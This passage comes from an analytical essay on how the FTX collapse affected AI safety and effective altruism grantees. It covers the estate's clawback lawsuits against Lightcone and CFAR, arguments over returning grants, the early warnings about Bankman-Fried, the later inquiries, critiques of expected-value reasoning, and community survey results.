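On 13 May 2024, the estate sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure and the company that owned Lightcone's Berkeley venue, the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone was a project within CFAR. The estate also sued a separate company called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., although its founder said it had done nothing except hold $50 in a bank account.

That founder was Oliver Habryka, who had worried in 2022 that abundant money was distorting his judgement. After the suit, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, all in 2022, and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The money had paid for shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research.

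Another $1 million was a deposit FTX had paid towards buying the inn. The estate described it as an unpaid loan. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the company handling the sale still held it. The purchase had closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company then could not reach anyone at the FTX affiliate that was due to get the deposit back. The total in dispute is uncertain, because Protos counts $4.9 million in transfers plus the deposit, almost $1 million more than Habryka's figures add up to.

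Lightcone had offered to settle for about $700,000, which Habryka described as a large part of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The offer was about 17.5% of the grants, and the estate rejected it without a counteroffer. A commenter noted that Lightcone's ability to pay would not be the only consideration if the deal also released CFAR and the company that owned the inn. Habryka could not reply in detail without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice.

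The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored its messages in 2023. Habryka confirmed that he had left some unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait, because the estate might not be ready to settle and could use anything he said against him. By 2024 he thought this had been "kind of a mistake", though he did not feel very guilty about it.

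On 21 June 2024, the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond. PacerMonitor's docket stops in early July, before any judgment or settlement.

### The November 2024 deadline and after

Under the U.S. Code, the estate generally had two years from the court's "order for relief" to sue. A voluntary bankruptcy filing counts as that order, so the deadline for the main FTX companies fell around 11 November 2024.

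As the time limit for suing approached, the estate filed many lawsuits. The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers* (2024) counted about 25 on 9 November. The defendants it described included the financier Anthony Scaramucci, the makers of a video game and a trader accused of draining hundreds of millions of dollars from the exchange, but no AI safety groups. Once the limit had passed, a grantee was much safer if it had neither been sued nor agreed to extend the time.

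In July 2025, the estate agreed to dismiss some of its other donation cases, which sought about $28.75 million from six political organisations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025). A dismissal can follow a private settlement, so it does not show that the recipients kept all the money.

One dispute still going on in 2026 concerned a charitable donation that FTX had not yet paid. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. The bankruptcy court ruled in his favour in January, and the trust recovering money for FTX's creditors appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

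### Whether to give the money back

A grantee might have a legal right to keep money that it felt it ought to return. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's call for stranded grantees called this "moral clawback risk", which applied even to people whose grants were too small for the estate to pursue.

The simplest argument for returning the money is that FTX may have taken it from its customers, who never agreed to fund AI safety. A charity that repays can do less work in the future, but it has already benefited somewhat from the grant, while the victims, as a commenter told Habryka, got nothing from it. The Alignment Research Center promised to return its $1.25 million, most of which it still had.

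Lightcone was in a harder position because it had almost no money left to return. Habryka said he would probably have given the money back if he could, and that he had tried to raise funds to do so. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

Whether grantees have a moral duty to return FTX money depends largely on who would pay. A grantee can return unspent money without taking anything from anyone else. One that has spent its grant has to repay it from later donations, which moves money from AI safety donors, who did nothing wrong, to FTX's creditors. This is a good reason to ask less of people who spent their grants honestly before November 2022. But forgiving all spent money would favour grantees who spent quickly and give the creditors nothing from the largest projects.

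Habryka thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" for charities, and said that several judges who had ruled against nonprofits had called for reform. He wanted the charity exemption to cover gifts from companies and foundations. His critic replied that this would not have protected Lightcone if FTX had intended to defraud its creditors, and that an exemption based on a share of profits would not have helped either, because FTX had reported large losses. The critic added that a much shorter period for recovering gifts could encourage companies that knew they were failing to give their money to favoured causes. The critic was more willing to protect gifts from individuals in debt, because a company has stricter duties to its creditors.

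Some grantees set the money aside until they knew more. This made sense for those who thought their duty depended on how much fraud there had been and whether customers would recover their losses, but it meant stopping work or finding other funds, for instance through Open Philanthropy's call.

A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would instead guarantee to cover any clawbacks. For a $50,000 grant with a 10% chance of being clawed back in full, the guarantee would cost $5,000 on average, a tenth of the cost of replacing the grant. Open Philanthropy did not plan to offer this. The commenter who had raised the moral risk warned that a guarantee could attract lawsuits, because few people would bother to sue a philosophy student with no savings, but the same student would be worth suing with an insurer behind them. For grantees who felt a moral duty to repay, the commenter suggested that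 a funder might match whatever they returned from their own money, so that they would not be generous entirely at someone else's expense.

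## What the collapse did to trust in funding based on theories of impact

After FTX failed, people had reason to doubt that funders pay what they promise, that grantmakers and their advisers judge people well, and that a long chain of reasoning about impact is a sound basis for spending money. A person could have one of these doubts without the others. For example, a student whose grant never arrived might still have thought AI safety was the best use of a philanthropist's money.

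### Whether promised money will arrive

A few people had estimated the risk of losses at FTX before the Future Fund broke its promises, which bears on whether a careful grantee could have allowed for the Fund's failure in advance. In the discussion under Will MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), one commenter checked old prediction logs and found that in November 2021 they had put the annual chance of FTX's customers losing money at 10%, and had lowered it to 5% by March 2022. The commenter had expected a hack or bad investments, not fraud. MacAskill cited a March 2022 estimate of 1.3% for a default on customers' funds, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

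For an organisation waiting for a second payment of $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000 if the funder has a 5% chance of failing and $2,600 if the chance is 1.3%. These figures are probably too low, since a fund that depends on one man's fortune can stop paying long before his customers lose anything. Even so, nobody would turn down the grant over an expected loss of this size. The main danger for a small organisation is losing half its income at once. It could have prepared by asking for earlier payment, or by hiring people only for as long as it had money in the bank. Earlier payment would not have protected it from a clawback.

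### The warnings from Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), effective altruists supplied its first money and most of its early staff, and the founders planned to give away half the profits. At a meeting in April 2018, the other four managers offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. In a document they wrote for the meeting, they accused him of lying, misreporting numbers and dismissing calls for better accounting. He refused, and they left with about half of the 30 employees.

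TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky around that time. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and one person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". TIME's sources were documents from the period and seven people, several of them anonymous. None of those who raised concerns warned of a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on that scale, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the split.

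Other former employees disputed parts of this account. One, who had left after about three months, blamed Bankman-Fried for the firm's troubles but described him as milder in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. Several more argued in the comments under the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues and under MacAskill's reflections.

| Complaint about Bankman-Fried | What former employees said |
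|---|---|
| He registered himself as sole owner after agreeing to share the firm | One was more than 80% confident that the story was more complicated; another called it backstabbing |
| He used his standing to silence critics | One had been free to warn job applicants against joining, and had signed no promise not to criticise the firm |
| The firm did not know how much money it had | The author who disputed other parts of the story agreed that the accounting was bad |
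| He hid a missing $4 million from investors, and the managers left over it | One of them looked up the agenda for the buyout meeting and did not find it there |

The complaint about accounting best predicted what happened at FTX, and *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* identifies it as the point on which people could have made a better forecast. Former staff still disagreed about what the accounting showed. One thought the dispute was mostly about Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk, which anyone could hear in his interviews. Another strongly rejected that reading and described him as someone who thought rules did not apply to him.

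### MacAskill's and Beckstead's explanations

Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an inquiry that was under way. In the resignation statement, he and his colleagues condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but did not mention 2018. MacAskill did not give a full account until April 2024, 17 months after the collapse. He wrote that his lawyers had opposed his speaking publicly, and that the investigators had come close to threatening to resign if he published a draft.

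MacAskill said he had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, a poor manager and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. At the time he believed the people who had left Alameda and thought it would fail. He said he had changed his mind by late 2021 for several reasons. The main investor in the dispute had kept some money in the firm. Alameda and FTX had succeeded enormously, and well-known investors such as Sequoia and BlackRock had backed them. Some of the people who had complained were trading on FTX, advising the Future Fund, recommending its grants or accepting them. One of the most hostile told him after the collapse that they had been as surprised as anyone.

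MacAskill also disputed a claim by Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer quoted in TIME, that he had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone. He remembered a heated conversation, but said he had since contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

His reasons are weaker than they look, because the people who left had claimed both that the business would fail and that its head could not be trusted with records and agreements. The company's success disproved the first claim but had little bearing on the second. If an honest founder and a dishonest one each have a 10% chance of building such a company, building it is no evidence of honesty. If the dishonest founder can also spend his customers' deposits, success may even be slight evidence against his honesty.

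The behaviour of former critics is also mixed evidence. MacAskill mentioned critics who took a grant or a paid role together with critics who kept their own savings on the exchange. A commenter pointed out that staying close to FTX meant staying close to money, so critics who took a grant or a paid role had a reason to forget old complaints. Critics who kept their savings there are much better evidence, since they stood to lose money if they were wrong.

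When Elon Musk texted William MacAskill in 2022 to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried as a possible partner in buying Twitter, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" If he had doubts, he could have accepted Bankman-Fried's money without recommending him to others.

People often defend the fund's advisers by pointing out that professional investors also missed the fraud, though they could have made fortunes by spotting it. A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* replied that the advisers knew more than investors did about Bankman-Fried's character and his circle. Both points are right, since investors were better placed to read the accounts and the advisers to hear from people who had worked for him.

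Neither group seems to have pressed the simplest questions. MacAskill now thinks it would have helped most to know how badly FTX was run, with no working board, risk department or chief financial officer. An adviser can ask who sits on a donor's board without settling a four-year-old quarrel. FTX had audited accounts, but commenters noted that the auditors had not examined its internal controls, so a clean audit would not have shown whether the company was well run.

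The collapse may be a reason to have less confidence in the fund's choice of grantees. The fund's staff and regrantors relied heavily on personal knowledge, and MacAskill admitted that he had been too quick to trust anyone who seemed to be on the effective altruist "team". The same habit could have misled a regrantor about a friend's project. But the pressure to believe in Bankman-Fried was much greater because he was paying for everything, while a regrantor who lost faith in a student could give the money to another one.

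### What the inquiries asked

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Zach Robinson, the head of Effective Ventures, announced in *EV updates* (2023) that Mintz had conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the investigation and had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years, confirmed that this summary was accurate. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, partly to protect witnesses who had spoken in confidence.

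That finding addresses the most serious suspicion, that the leaders knew about the theft, but few informed critics had claimed this. They wanted to know who had heard the warnings, what each person did about them, and whether anyone had thought it their job to check. One commenter on MacAskill's post had taken concerns to the Centre for Effective Altruism's understaffed community health team, and others replied that such a team was never equipped to assess a business. Another thought Beckstead, as head of the foundation, was clearly responsible for checking.

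Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over its handling of FTX. In a passage quoted in *We need an independent investigation*, she wrote that there had been "extensive and significant mistakes" that nobody had addressed, and that some leaders had ignored warning signs. She wanted an outside inquiry with public results. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the organisation's head agreed that the organisation had made mistakes that hurt the community, and noted that many kinds of mistake fall short of complicity in a crime.

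The Charity Commission looked at the narrower question of whether the British charity's trustees had protected it. It was satisfied that they had acted quickly to safeguard its assets and resolve conflicts of interest. A reader of the full findings objected, in a comment on *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, that a movement critical of ineffective charities had let one of its core organisations go without some basic controls. Both inquiries concerned Effective Ventures and did not cover the Future Fund's own checks on its donor.

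### Expected value in finance and in grants

Some critics blamed the reasoning itself. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, as Kahn reported. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* argued that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the fraud partly on the basis of consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts by their results. Applied to AI grants, the argument runs like this:

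1. Effective altruists compare actions by expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability.
2. If a result is valuable enough, a small chance of it can justify a large and nearly certain cost.
3. Bankman-Fried reasoned this way about money, and it led him to reckless bets and then to fraud.
4. Longtermist funders reason this way when they pay for a project with a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe.
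5. So the fraud is a reason to distrust their grants.

The first two statements describe the method fairly, and the fourth describes much of the Future Fund's AI work. People disagree about how Bankman-Fried got from the method to the fraud, and about whether grants share the feature that went wrong.

The method can be dangerous in finance. Suppose a trader with $1 billion can make a bet that doubles his money 60% of the time and loses all of it otherwise. Its expected value is $1.2 billion. If he stakes everything five times in a row, the expected value rises to about $2.5 billion, but there is only an 8% chance he has any money left. Most rich people would stop early, because a second billion adds little to their lives. A donor who thinks every extra dollar does as much good as the last has no such reason to stop. Bankman-Fried seems to have held a view close to this. A former employee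 recalled him saying publicly that the company had bet everything on FTX while putting the chance of success below 20%.

In MacAskill's 2022 example of 100 small grants of $100,000 each, the funder can lose no more than $10 million, and the failure of one project does not end the others. If each grant has a 1% chance of a great success, the funder has about a 63% chance of at least one. The same formula applies to the trader's bets, but their danger comes from staking everything again and again. An argument against doing that does not apply to small grants, such as one for a summer course in AI safety.

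Consent is another difference, though only a partial one. FTX's customers never agreed to the bets made with their deposits, whereas a funder normally risks its own money. But some AI projects, including Elicit and the proposed suppliers of training data, could also harm people who had no say in them, by speeding up the development of powerful AI. Their funder weighs a small chance of great benefit against a small chance of great harm and can measure neither, and outsiders bear the harm. The critics' argument is strongest for these projects, and it would have been equally strong if FTX had been honest.

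MacAskill replied to the charge by saying that effective altruists should oppose reasoning in which the end justifies the means. Kahn noticed that the passages MacAskill cited from his own work and Toby Ord's rested partly on a calculation that wrongdoing, once exposed, would harm the cause more than it had helped. A rule that rests only on this calculation gives weak protection, since someone who expects to get away with fraud can calculate differently. In 2024 MacAskill added a reason that does not depend on being caught. He argued that nobody should be very confident that only results matter, so people should also respect ordinary moral prohibitions.

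It is much harder to show that the philosophy caused the crime. A former colleague who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried did not think his flaws came from effective altruism, and suspected that he cared more about power than about doing good. The colleague asked readers to give this guess hardly any weight. The critical commenter claimed that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. But nearly all of that figure comes from one fraud, and people thought to make the comparison only because that fraud had happened. One case can't show how often the philosophy leads its followers to commit fraud.

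The simplest defence of the grants is that a donor's dishonesty has no bearing on whether a grantee's theory of impact was right. This holds for research and teaching, since a student on the ML Safety Scholars course learned as much machine learning as she would have with an honest donor's money. It fails for grants meant to enlarge or promote effective altruism, the area to which the fund had given most by June 2022, because their theories of impact depended on the movement's good reputation, which the donor's fraud damaged.

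Even a research grant depended on the money arriving and the grantee being able to keep it, a step its theory of impact probably left out. If a project had a 10% chance of success and the donor had a 10% chance of failing first, the project's real chance was nearer 9%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the other steps, but unlike those steps, the donor's risk of failing was something people could have investigated in 2022.

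### What surveys measured

Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to its annual survey of effective altruists in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that the crisis had given 58% of respondents concerns about the organisations that run and fund the movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy. It had given 48% concerns about the leaders of those organisations, and 55% concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles, while 66% said they did not. The survey also found that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, excluding FTX's own staff.

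Within the movement, the collapse hurt trust in people far more than trust in the reasoning. People who prioritized longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less worried on every question, perhaps because they had thought the arguments through or had more invested in them. Rethink Priorities did not ask whether people still expected funders to keep their promises, so the survey cannot show how far that kind of trust fell.

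The sample also limits what the figures can show. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who took the main survey agreed to answer the extra questions, and another 300 answered through a separate link. Anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to be among them. The survey also did not cover outsiders, including founders who might have applied to a new AI safety fund.

A smaller follow-up survey of 398 people ran from December 2023 to early January 2024. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers reported that average satisfaction with the community had fallen from 6.99 out of 10 just after the collapse to 6.77. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and in Open Philanthropy had also fallen a little, although most people still trusted both. About 46% wanted the movement to change more than it had because of FTX, and 26% did not. 31% had stopped using the name "EA"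 but still promoted the same projects, and under 3% had stopped donating.

By then FTX was one complaint among many. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, and 16% said the same of an excessive focus on AI, catastrophic risks or longtermism. The complaint about focus, unlike the one about FTX, directly concerns the reasoning behind AI grants, but people were already making it before the collapse.

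The annual survey showed only a slight decline in average satisfaction, from 7.26 in 2020 to 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, which could be due to chance. The 2024 figure does not prove a recovery from the follow-up survey's 6.77, because the follow-up drew on a much smaller group and recruited it differently. The number of people taking the annual survey had also dropped to 2,078.

The best available figures for the period since then measure activity. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20–25% in the first year of its new strategy, well above its target of 7.5–10%. The centre was measuring its own success, and people can attend a conference without trusting its organisers. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse of confidence among the people AI safety funders mostly draw on.

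### What funders and grantees changed

Effective Ventures adopted new procedures for vetting donors and planned to turn its projects into separate legal entities so that trouble at one would do less harm to the others. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund while sitting on the board of a charity it funded, decided to stay off boards for a while. The movement had reason to make these changes before FTX collapsed. Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and another donor whom MacAskill had courted, was criminally charged in October 2020 over the exchange's weak money-laundering controls and later pleaded guilty.

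Before the collapse, the trustees of Our World in Data showed that a charity could check a donor and decline $7.5 million. But a student can hardly investigate a billionaire, so the work has to fall on the fund and its largest grantees. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* argues for checks that run by default, because a system that waits for warning signs depends on somebody recognising them.

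Having more than one funder makes an organisation less likely to lose all its funding at once. Suppose its only funder has a 5% chance of failing each year. If two independent funders each pay half, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 10%. The organisation loses funding more often, but the losses are usually ones it can survive. The benefit is smaller if the funders' fortunes fall together, as Open Philanthropy's did in the year that Bankman-Fried's disappeared.

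In practice, few AI safety groups could spread their risk this way. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* wrote in 2024 that Effective Ventures had only one important donor, meaning Open Philanthropy. Another thought many organisations had become more dependent on Open Philanthropy since the collapse. Several apparent alternatives were not fully independent of it. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, had received part of its money from Open Philanthropy.

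By mid-2026 the newer channels had done little to change this. The Future Fund had responded to the small circle of funders by regranting through many independent people. Manifund continued this approach, but with far less money.

Reserves are harder for grantees to arrange alone. An organisation that spends $200,000 a year needs $100,000 to cover six months of costs, and a funder that compares projects by the good each dollar does will see that money as idle. The grantee needs the funder to decide that its survival is worth paying for, even though the reserve is meant to protect it if that same funder fails.

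The questions about impact on application forms seem to have changed least. The funders whose forms Elizabeth quoted in July 2023 still asked for a path to impact, and none of the questions she quoted were about what the applicant would do if the money stopped halfway.

Manifund shifted the job of explaining a grant to its regrantors and publishes their reasons, so a reader can compare those reasons a year later with what the project did. That comparison tests a regrantor's judgement of people and plans, which the collapse had put in doubt, but it cannot test the last steps of a theory of impact any better than the Future Fund could.
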